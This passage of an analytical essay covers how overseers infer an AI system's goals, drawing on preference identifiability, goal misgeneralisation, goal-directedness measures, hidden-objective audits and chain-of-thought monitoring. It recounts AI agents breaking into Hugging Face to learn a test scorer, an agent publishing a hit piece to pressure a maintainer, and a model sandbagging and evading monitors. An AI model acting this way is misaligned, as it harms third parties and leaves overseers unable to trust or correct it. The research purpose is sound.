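P(tea) = 1/(1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much she prefers tea to coffee and β is how reliably her choices follow her preferences. If β is zero, she might as well toss a coin.

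Suppose she picks tea 73 per cent of the time. At least three explanations fit:

| β | d | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She slightly prefers tea and chooses fairly reliably |
| 0.1 | 10 | She strongly prefers tea but chooses very unreliably |
| −1 | −1 | She slightly prefers coffee but tends to pick the drink she likes less |

The formula depends only on β multiplied by d, which is 1 in each row. If she picks tea on 731 mornings out of 1,000, an observer can be fairly confident that the product is between 0.86 and 1.14. Observing more mornings would narrow this range but would never reveal the separate values of β and d.

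To prevent her mistakes, an assistant would have to know which row was right. It should always bring tea if either of the first two rows is right, and coffee if the third is. The difference between the first two rows matters if she shares a pot with a friend who prefers coffee by 3 on the same scale, because her preference for tea outweighs the friend's if d is 10 but not if d is 1.

If the assistant assumes that β is positive, it can conclude that she prefers tea. If it assumes that β is exactly 1, it can also conclude that d is 1. But it can't tell from the record of her choices whether either assumption is true.

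Watching her make other choices doesn't solve the problem. If she picks tea over juice 95 per cent of the time, and β is the same for both choices, her preference for tea over juice is about 2.9 times her preference for tea over coffee. All three explanations still fit, with preferences for tea over juice of 2.9, 29 and −2.9. The assistant could ask her which drink she prefers, but her answer is also behaviour, and someone who tends to pick the wrong drink might also tend to give the wrong answer.

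Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into a policy π. The planner includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if

p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that any reward function fits any behaviour if we assume nothing about the person's planner, meaning how they turn goals into actions. For any reward function, we can define a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. The paper assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't narrow down the reward function.

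Because of this, someone trying to help her could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues about agents that receive corrupted rewards. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever the helper does, under some possible reward function their regret is at least half the worst possible.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

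When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference favours the wrong explanations, such as the tea drinker who prefers coffee or a planner that ignores what its owner wants. They measure simplicity by description length, counting the planner and the reward function together.

Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, because a short program can apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. But some empty explanations are hardly any longer. In one, the person wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does, and always takes the largest immediate reward.

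A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to include more than an empty one, such as which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of their preferences would have to specify how strong this effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If such details added only 100 bits to the explanation, a simplicity prior would favour the empty one by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

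Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that every sensible explanation is longer. Their argument about opposite goals is more secure. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner, the behaviour stays the same, and the description grows by little more than two minus signs. Reversing both in the explanation with β = 1 and d = 1 gives the one with β = −1 and d = −1.

Someone could design a programming language that makes the sensible explanation very short, but they would already need to know which explanation was sensible. Considering how long the programs take to run doesn't solve the problem either.

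Another objection, suggested by Dennett's view of goals, is that if two explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, there may be no fact about which is true. This is reasonable if we only want to predict an agent that never changes. But overseers also correct AIs and make them more capable. If they improved an AI's planning without changing its reward function, they would need to know which parts of its behaviour came from its planning and which from its reward function. They also never see what it would do in every situation, so they must choose between explanations that predict different future behaviour.

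### How people read each other

People infer what others want all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include judgements about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. We assume, for example, that someone who usually drinks tea likes it, and that someone who cries out after touching a hot stove didn't want to be burned.

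These assumptions vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about which choices are rational in experiments on risk, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. But the assumptions are similar enough for most everyday purposes, probably because people have similar bodies and brains and grow up among other people.

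An AI that observed people without any assumptions about how their choices relate to their goals couldn't work out what they wanted, however well it predicted their behaviour. With the wrong assumptions, it might be confident and mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that the buyers really like the products. An AI could also decide that a person's choices were mistakes and take control away from her for her own good.

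*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes efforts to supply better assumptions, either by building in what psychologists know about human behaviour or by learning a model of it from data. In one study, researchers learned the model of behaviour and the reward function in two separate steps, and found significant practical difficulties.

People are likely to interpret an AI's behaviour using assumptions that work for other people. If a colleague apologises and changes her plan, we assume she regrets the first one. An AI might apologise because raters rewarded apologies in training. We don't know whether an AI's mind works enough like ours for our usual inferences to be right, so overseers can't rely on those inferences to find out.

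The theorem applies equally to humans observing an AI and to an AI observing humans. It therefore supports the claim that each side's goals could look opaque to the other, but only when the observer has nothing except behaviour to go on. An AI might have learned suitable assumptions about people from human writing, while people have no comparable body of writing by AIs with unfamiliar goals.

### Different goals, same means

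Even if overseers know how an AI plans, they may learn little about its final goal from its plans, because agents with very different final goals tend to seek resources, keep running and protect their goals from change. AI researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

Suppose one AI wants titanium cubes and another wants to calculate digits of pi. Both might spend years buying power stations and copying their software to distant computers, so these steps might not help an observer tell which AI has which goal.

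The two AIs' purchases probably wouldn't match exactly. The cube maximizer would need more titanium, and the other AI more computer chips. Small differences can add up. If one goal led an AI to buy power in 95 per cent of weeks and the other in 90 per cent, buying it every week for a year would be about 17 times as likely under the first goal. But the observer would have to think of both goals and work out what each would lead an AI to buy. That would be impossible for an inexpressible goal unless someone had another way to predict its effects. An AI that knew it was being watched could also buy things it didn't need.

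### The agents that ran past the coin

An AI's overseers have more evidence about its goals than they would have about a stranger's, because they can find out what its training rewarded. They can rule out many goals this way, but several may still fit the training record equally well.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing else. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so an agent that simply went right would also collect the reward.

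The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

Scores alone can hide the problem. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. Without the baseline, the trained agent's score would look like partial success. The trained agent was probably just better at avoiding monsters and lava, and ran into many of the coins on its way right.

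To test whether the agent wanted to reach the wall at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through. But the agent also had a component called a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead and guided the agent's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. So the agent's behaviour suggested that its goal was to go right, while the critic's values suggested that the goal was to reach the wall, and neither suggested that it was to get the coin.

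In another test, an agent got rewards only for opening chests, and needed a key for each one. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying. It seemed to treat collecting keys, an instrumental goal, as a final one.

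A third agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When offered a red line or a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had never required it to distinguish colour from shape, so nobody could have predicted this preference from its training scores.

Varying the coin's position during training helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent was much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. But both teams already suspected that the agent might learn to go right instead of pursuing the coin, and an overseer who hadn't thought of that possibility wouldn't have known to vary its position.

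Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried to remove the need for this knowledge. They first worked out when ordinary training can fail. Suppose the best possible score in each level is at most 1, and the wrong goal leads to different behaviour in only 1 per cent of training levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best score, it may stop with this one. If such levels make up 90 per cent of the agent's new environment, and it can lose more than 0.5 in each, its average loss could exceed 0.45.

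One alternative to ordinary training uses an opponent that looks for levels where the agent does much worse than the best possible agent. If a mouse ignores the cheese and always runs to the corner, the opponent keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. An agent trained well enough against a perfect opponent will provably score close to the best possible result in any mixture of the available levels. In experiments with imperfect opponents in simple grid worlds, agents trained this way pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained in the ordinary way, but some still did so.

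This is encouraging, because the overseers don't need to know what the wrong goal is, or even have a concept for it. But they do need to create the situations in which it would lead the agent astray and give the correct reward there, so the method wouldn't help with situations that no simulator could produce or results that the overseers couldn't judge.

### Measuring an agent's direction

Overseers might first try to establish whether an AI is pursuing any goal before asking what that goal is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts behaviour. Its score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares those predictions with random guesses.

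Consider a mouse that can go left or right and finds the cheese on one side. The researchers choose an outcome to measure, here whether the mouse gets the cheese, and a utility function that makes cheese better than no cheese. They then model mice of every level of skill. Each model reaches the cheese with a given probability but is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice like this one, the models follow the same formula as the tea drinker. The score for an agent with n options is

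average log p(choice) − log(1/n)

where p is the probability that the best-fitting model gives to what the agent actually does. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score is −0.50 + 0.69, or 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores zero.

The tea drinker would score about 0.11 for the goal of getting tea and the same for the goal of getting coffee, because the measure gives an agent that reliably avoids an outcome the same score as one that reliably seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. Choosing the sign this way assumes that agents try to get what they want, which is the same assumption that broke the tie in the tea example.

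The measure also can't always distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose an AI's actions affect its final goal only through how much money it ends up with. MacDermott and colleagues prove that its actions will then appear at least as directed towards money as towards the final goal.

If nobody knows an agent's utility function, a program can search for one that predicts the agent well, but someone still has to choose which outcomes to measure. Langosco and colleagues used a related method in a small grid world, where the possible goals were all the squares an agent could reach. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was goal-directed, and only 0.07 for one that got stuck. It could tell them apart because the square the first agent was heading for was already among the possible goals.

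At the chemical plant, the AI might get a low score if its overseers recorded only costs, temperatures and total output. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may mean only that nobody measured the right thing. The score would probably be high if the overseers instead used the program that recognises the AI's favoured mixtures. They wouldn't have to understand what the mixtures had in common, but they would need a measurement that could identify them.

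If observers record everything to avoid choosing what to record, a sufficiently flexible search could find a utility function that fits whatever the AI does. In the extreme case, any AI that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the maximum goal-directedness score for the "goal" of performing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

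One remedy is to penalise complicated utility functions, but like any simplicity prior, this would count against goals that are simple only in the AI's ontology. The score also applies only to the situations tested, so the CoinRun agent would have looked strongly directed towards coins in its training levels.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a system might reveal which outcomes matter to it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this would work. Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want to win his money and believe, based on the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. Her call is the same either way. If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour,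 and whether she called when they were good or when they were bad. But this works only if the variables called "cards" and "behaviour" stand for those things, and the variables inside a trained network have no such labels.

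## What overseers have found in real systems

Overseers of real AI systems usually have more evidence than behaviour alone. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, engineers can ask a model thousands of questions, and researchers can inspect and change its internal workings. People have used all three to work out the goals of particular systems, and their first guesses have sometimes been wrong.

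### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into some of its systems. According to Willison (2026), the company blamed an "agentic security-research harness", meaning software that runs AI agents, but did not yet know which model the harness used. The company had a detailed record of what the intruders did but little idea why they did it.

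Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI said that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". On this account, the agents took the solutions to cheat on the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, gave a different explanation. METR evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices with access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

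Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and tells it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks had already found another way to work out the hidden data, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method, so a stolen answer would have been of little use. They hoped that Hugging Face held the scorer's code, or records showing how it had judged other attempts.

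The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check on the method, so the answers the agents already had would have passed. Someone who didn't know about this false belief could hardly have guessed why the agents wanted more than the answers.

METR classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several motives:

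| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Getting the program they were meant to attack reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

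These figures add up to 367, so the average agent had nearly four motives. Interest in solutions or records was almost as common as interest in the scorer. METR bases its conclusion more on a second classification, by main motive. About 60 per cent of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or records. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the records to learn about the scorer.

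The percentages are also less reliable than they look, because an AI did the classifying. METR had no time to read such long transcripts, so it gave the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed that Sol often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. The broad conclusion is more reliable than the numbers because it also fits what the agents needed.

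OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to pass a test, but disagree about an instrumental goal, namely whether the agents needed the answers or the marking scheme. The goal was hidden from Hugging Face and partly hidden from OpenAI, but anyone who has sat an exam could understand it once METR had described it.

Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to pass. They freely shared discoveries that couldn't improve their own scores, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts. One agent hesitated to end its run early for an experiment that would help only the others, but eventually agreed, writing "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

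In a person, this would look like loyalty, and METR describes the agents as altruistic towards their peers. But the agent thought it had already spoiled its own chance of passing, so it may have felt it was giving up little. Training may also explain some of the cooperation. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have treated messages from strangers as instructions. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Helping the group might have been a final goal, a habit, or a form of obedience.

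The limits the agents set themselves look more arbitrary than their main goal. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One explained its decision to carry on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Yet when an agent asked the group whether it could politely email a researcher to request access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. The rule is easy to state, but it is hard to see why an agent willing to break into a company's servers would refuse to ask a researcher for data.

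METR's conclusions depend on the agents' written reasoning being a fair guide to their motives. There is some reason to trust it, since the agents discussed fooling the scorer quite openly, did not seem to expect the scorer to read their reasoning, and rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. A more direct test would have been to give new copies of the agents the scorer's code and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. METR couldn't try this because it had no way to run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down.

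The incident also fits a warning sign that experts had proposed a month earlier. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect AIs operating beyond human control. The specialists thought one of the most useful signs was a mismatch between skill and purpose, such as a trivial objective pursued with state-level sophistication. In this case, about 700 agents attacked a company to find out how a test is marked. But an observer can notice such a mismatch only after working out the objective. When Hugging Face detected the intrusion, it could see that the attack was sophisticated but not that its purpose was trivial.

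### The agent that attacked a reviewer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. The project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. In a blog post, the agent then accused Shambaugh of prejudice and said he had rejected the code because he felt threatened by AI.

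In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh concluded that the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code. His evidence was mainly what the agent wrote. The agent had searched for information about him, argued that he was a hypocrite, and in a second post listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned. Its website described its mission as "to bootstrap my existence by creating value through code". Shambaugh thought it likely that no human had told it to attack him.

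The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he had neither asked for the post nor read it before it appeared. His anonymity and obvious reason to deny responsibility make him a less reliable witness, but his account agrees with Shambaugh's guess.

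Even if he was telling the truth, the agent may not have been trying to get its code accepted. Agents of this kind have a file that describes their personality. In remarks quoted by Slashdot, Shambaugh said the most likely explanation was that the agent's file "was primed for drama", which would mean the agent was playing a combative character. He put the chance that a human was posing as an AI at 5 per cent. One reader of Shambaugh's post suggested instead that the agent had taken a standard angry blog post and filled in the details. A model trained on many attacks on gatekeepers could write another without aiming to achieve anything by it.

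404 Media was more sceptical and referred to "the alleged AI agent". It pointed out that people had passed off a lot of human activity as the work of AIs on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

The agent's later behaviour doesn't show what goal it had, if any. If it had been determined to get this change into matplotlib, it might have tried another approach when the attack failed. Instead, it apologised and went on submitting code to other projects. One would expect this from an agent that wanted to contribute as widely as possible, but also from an agent that wrote whatever suited the latest message.

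The Decoder also reports that the operator switched between several AI models, so there may not have been a single mind with a goal. If different models took turns acting as MJ Rathbun, whatever stayed the same probably came from the personality file and the agent's saved notes. Someone might learn more about the agent's goals from those files than from any of the models.

Pride, revenge, ambition and a taste for drama are all familiar motives, and each explains the post fairly well, so this case doesn't require a strange goal. The motive is hard to identify because a few blog posts don't contain enough evidence to choose among them.

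### Odd words in the reasoning

In both of these cases, people could read most of what the agents wrote, but this is not always true. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AIs for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The paper includes passages of reasoning in which OpenAI's model o3 used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "watchers" in ways that don't fit their ordinary English meanings.

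"Watchers" sounds sinister, and some readers took it to mean the people or programs monitoring the model. Others saw no reason to connect the words to a hidden goal. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), a LessWrong post by 1a3orn, collects several possible explanations. The model might have developed a more efficient language for its own use, or might be deliberately disguising its thoughts. The words might also be harmless by-products of training. If a model happened to use "overshadow" in many successful answers, gradient descent could have reinforced the word along with the reasoning that helped.

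These explanations predict different results when the odd words are removed or replaced. If the words are by-products, deleting them should make little difference to the model's answers. If they are shorthand, deleting them should make the answers worse, but replacing them with a good ordinary paraphrase should not. The most troubling result would be a word that was necessary for the model's answers and that no paraphrase could replace. Even then, the word might stand for a step in a calculation and have nothing to do with the model's goals.

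METR had the same problem at OpenAI. In its report, METR marks parts of the agents' reasoning that its investigators weren't sure they understood. One agent asked another to explore a way to bind a "forge", and METR says it doesn't know what this means. But the investigators could tell from the rest of the conversation that the agents were discussing how to get past the scorer.

### Can overseers keep reading the reasoning?

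Investigators could not have worked out the Hugging Face agents' motives so quickly without the agents' written reasoning. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers helped write a paper on monitoring such reasoning, which they called valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reported that the new model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it underperformed on purpose without being caught and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI's more detailed system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra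 model*.

Forkast reports that control rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. It also says that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which a network repeats some of its internal steps before it produces any text. Work done in those steps would not appear in the written reasoning.

OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests the danger may arise mostly in tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

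That comparison would be more reassuring if Astra were as easy to monitor as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80 of them. If Astra then received 40 flags, it might have misbehaved in 50 tasks, with the monitor still catching 80 per cent, or in 100 tasks, with the monitor catching only 40 per cent. The first explanation may well be right, since a monitor can recognise much misbehaviour from actions alone and OpenAI's other tests also found improvement. But the less a model reveals in its reasoning, the less its overseers can infer from a small number of flags.

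OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning. Pierucci and colleagues point to a limitation that would remain even if a model wrote down everything. People build monitors to detect things they have already named, such as deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power. A monitor that checked every word could still miss a goal outside these categories.

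### Asking a model what it prefers

Researchers can also try to discover a model's goals by asking it to make choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues showed language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the answers. They gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance of choosing x over y is

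P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and the variances are both 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better, and their preferences were less often circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues took this as evidence that value systems emerge as models get larger.

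Some of the values were disturbing. The researchers varied the number of lives at stake to work out how many lives of one group a model treated as equal to one life of another. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. It also seemed to rank its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. No one had asked for these exchange rates, and they became visible only after many questions, so if they really are part of the model's goals, they were hidden and are arbitrary.

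But a shocking exchange rate can come from a weak preference. To calculate the rates, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N lives has the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

where a measures how much the model cares about the number of lives and b can differ between countries. Suppose a is 0.1 for both countries, and b is 0.23 higher for Japan. Multiplying the number of American lives by ten adds 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, so ten American lives are worth one Japanese life. Yet if the number of lives is the same on both sides and the variances are 0.5, this model chooses the Japanese lives only 59 per cent of the time. Much of the ten-to-one rate comes from the model's indifference to numbers, and relatively little from its view of Americans.

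The format of the questions may also create a preference. A model that has to choose between two groups of people must pick one, even if it would have called them equal given the option. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to surveys of cultural values changed considerably with how the questions were presented. People's survey answers also depend on wording, so this doesn't prove that models have no preferences, but it does mean that one set of questions is weak evidence for an exact exchange rate.

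These measurements would be more convincing if they predicted how a model behaves on real tasks. A model might answer questions about imaginary deaths consistently, yet never let nationality affect how it treats anyone. The utilities would then describe only its survey answers, and overseers would still have to find out what outcomes it pursues.

### A wrong goal or no steady goal

When an AI fails in a strange way, it may be tempting to look for the strange goal behind the failure. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) investigates the possibility that there often isn't one. The researchers gave models the same problem many times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. For numerical answers:

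average squared error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / average squared error

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. A third model, which alternates between 10 and 14, has an average squared error of 8, half from bias and half from variance, so its incoherence is 0.5.

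An AI that reliably pursued the wrong goal should make errors like the first model's. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned. On easy tasks, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones, but on hard tasks they were often no better, and sometimes worse. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

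The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a goal nobody wanted. If so, overseers might waste their time trying to work out the purpose of a bizarre failure.

This conclusion depends on what the researchers measure. The AI at the chemical plant refilled a drained tank by a different method each time but always produced a similar set of mixtures. Its methods would look incoherent even though its results would look highly coherent. A model can also be consistently wrong without having a goal, for example because it has learned a false fact.

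The Hugging Face agents showed both patterns. Individually, many of them reasoned incoherently. They chased rumours, made confident predictions that failed, and often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. But hundreds of them still shared the aim of satisfying the scorer. They worked on it for days and kept trying new approaches when old ones failed.

### Searching for a planted goal

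The most direct test of whether people can discover an AI's hidden goal is to give it one and ask someone else to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to write whatever it believed would get high scores from reward models (programs that score a language model's answers during training), even when this made its answers worse for the user.

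The researchers invented 52 biases for reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. They trained the model on made-up documents describing these biases, then trained it to act on most of them. It then exploited other biases that its training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit the objective when asked.

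Four teams then had three days to investigate the model. They knew that something might be wrong with it but not what. Three teams could examine the network's weights and search its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not discover the objective.

One method the successful teams used was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features that people then try to label. When a feature seemed to concern reward models, a team could look for training documents that activated it. Teams also searched the training data directly and tried unusual prompts that might get the model to reveal more than it would in a normal conversation.

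Only four teams took part, and the fourth may also have been less lucky, so the result doesn't show how much each kind of access helps. The training data was especially useful because it contained documents that described the biases in plain English. If a goal arose by accident, the training data would probably contain no such documents.

Later researchers have tried to automate the search. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues gave the same model to an AI investigator, which found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many attempts, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. If attempts were independent, at least one of every ten would succeed about 75 per cent of the time. The gap between 42 and 75 per cent suggests that recognising a correct explanation among several wrong ones is also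 difficult.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of cases, with 56 models and 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. In its tests, tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not always help an AI investigator that had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results.

Humans wrote the objective in all of these experiments, so it could always be expressed in human terms. The experiments therefore test whether investigators can find a hidden goal, but not whether they would recognise or understand one that can't be expressed in human terms. Researchers can also check the investigators' conclusions against the known objective. The overseers of an ordinary model don't know whether it has a hidden goal, so if they search and find nothing, they can't tell whether there was no such goal or they missed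 it.

Researchers could make a harder test by planting a goal that nobody had described. They might train one network to sort images or chemical mixtures into two groups by a rule that no person had chosen, then train a second to bring about more of whatever the first put in one group. Because nobody would have written the goal down, the auditors would have to predict which outcomes the second network preferred. If they eventually found a short description of the rule, the goal would have been only hidden. If they could predict the network's choices but never describe the rule, the goal would be closer to inexpressible.

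### Translating activity into words

People still have to work out what each feature in a sparse autoencoder means, but natural language autoencoders, as Pierucci and colleagues describe them, generate the descriptions themselves. One part of the system turns a pattern of activity inside a model into ordinary text, and another part tries to reconstruct the pattern from that text alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information about the pattern the text must contain.

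This lets overseers measure how much a description leaves out. A poor reconstruction could mean that the activity represents something hard to express, that the system describes it badly, or that much of it is noise.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the explanation is good. If the part that writes the description and the part that reconstructs the pattern from it learn together, they might give words private meanings, as the agents did in the experiments on invented languages. The text could say "a sad letter" whenever the model was processing a tax calculation, and the second part would still reconstruct the pattern perfectly. One check is to reword the description without changing its meaning. If the reconstruction then fails, it was relying on something other than what the words mean to people.

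A description can also be nearly complete and still omit what matters most. Arditi and colleagues could change whether a model refused requests by altering one direction in its activity. If a goal depended on something that small, a system could reconstruct the overall pattern very accurately without mentioning the goal.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal activity that a model could report in words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, identifies internal patterns that make particular words more likely to appear later in the model's output. They call the set of these patterns J-space and compare it to the global workspace described in theories of consciousness. In those theories, the workspace makes some information widely available in the brain, including for speech, while much other processing happens outside it. J-space likewise makes up only part of a model's internal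 activity.

People may be able to describe activity outside J-space even if the model can't report it, so such activity isn't necessarily a xeno-representation. Researchers might even find an ordinary goal there.

Such a goal would be easy to miss for anyone who relied on the model's explanations. Researchers could look for one by changing activity outside J-space while the model worked on a task. If its choices changed but its stated reasons stayed the same, they would have found something that affected the model's behavior without appearing in its explanations. They would then need to vary the task to learn whether the model was pursuing a particular outcome or had only changed how it worked.

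## How human goals look to an AI

An AI trying to work out human goals starts with better evidence than its overseers have about its own goals. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of writing in which people explain what they want and argue about whether they should want it. Any claim that human goals look similarly opaque to an AI has to account for this advantage.

An AI could do three things with a human goal. Suppose a widower drives forty miles every Sunday to put flowers on his wife's grave. An AI might **predict** what this goal leads him to do, such as making the drive even in the rain. It might **state** the goal by saying that he wants to honour her memory. It might also **be moved** by the goal, and help him look after the grave even if this served none of the AI's other goals.

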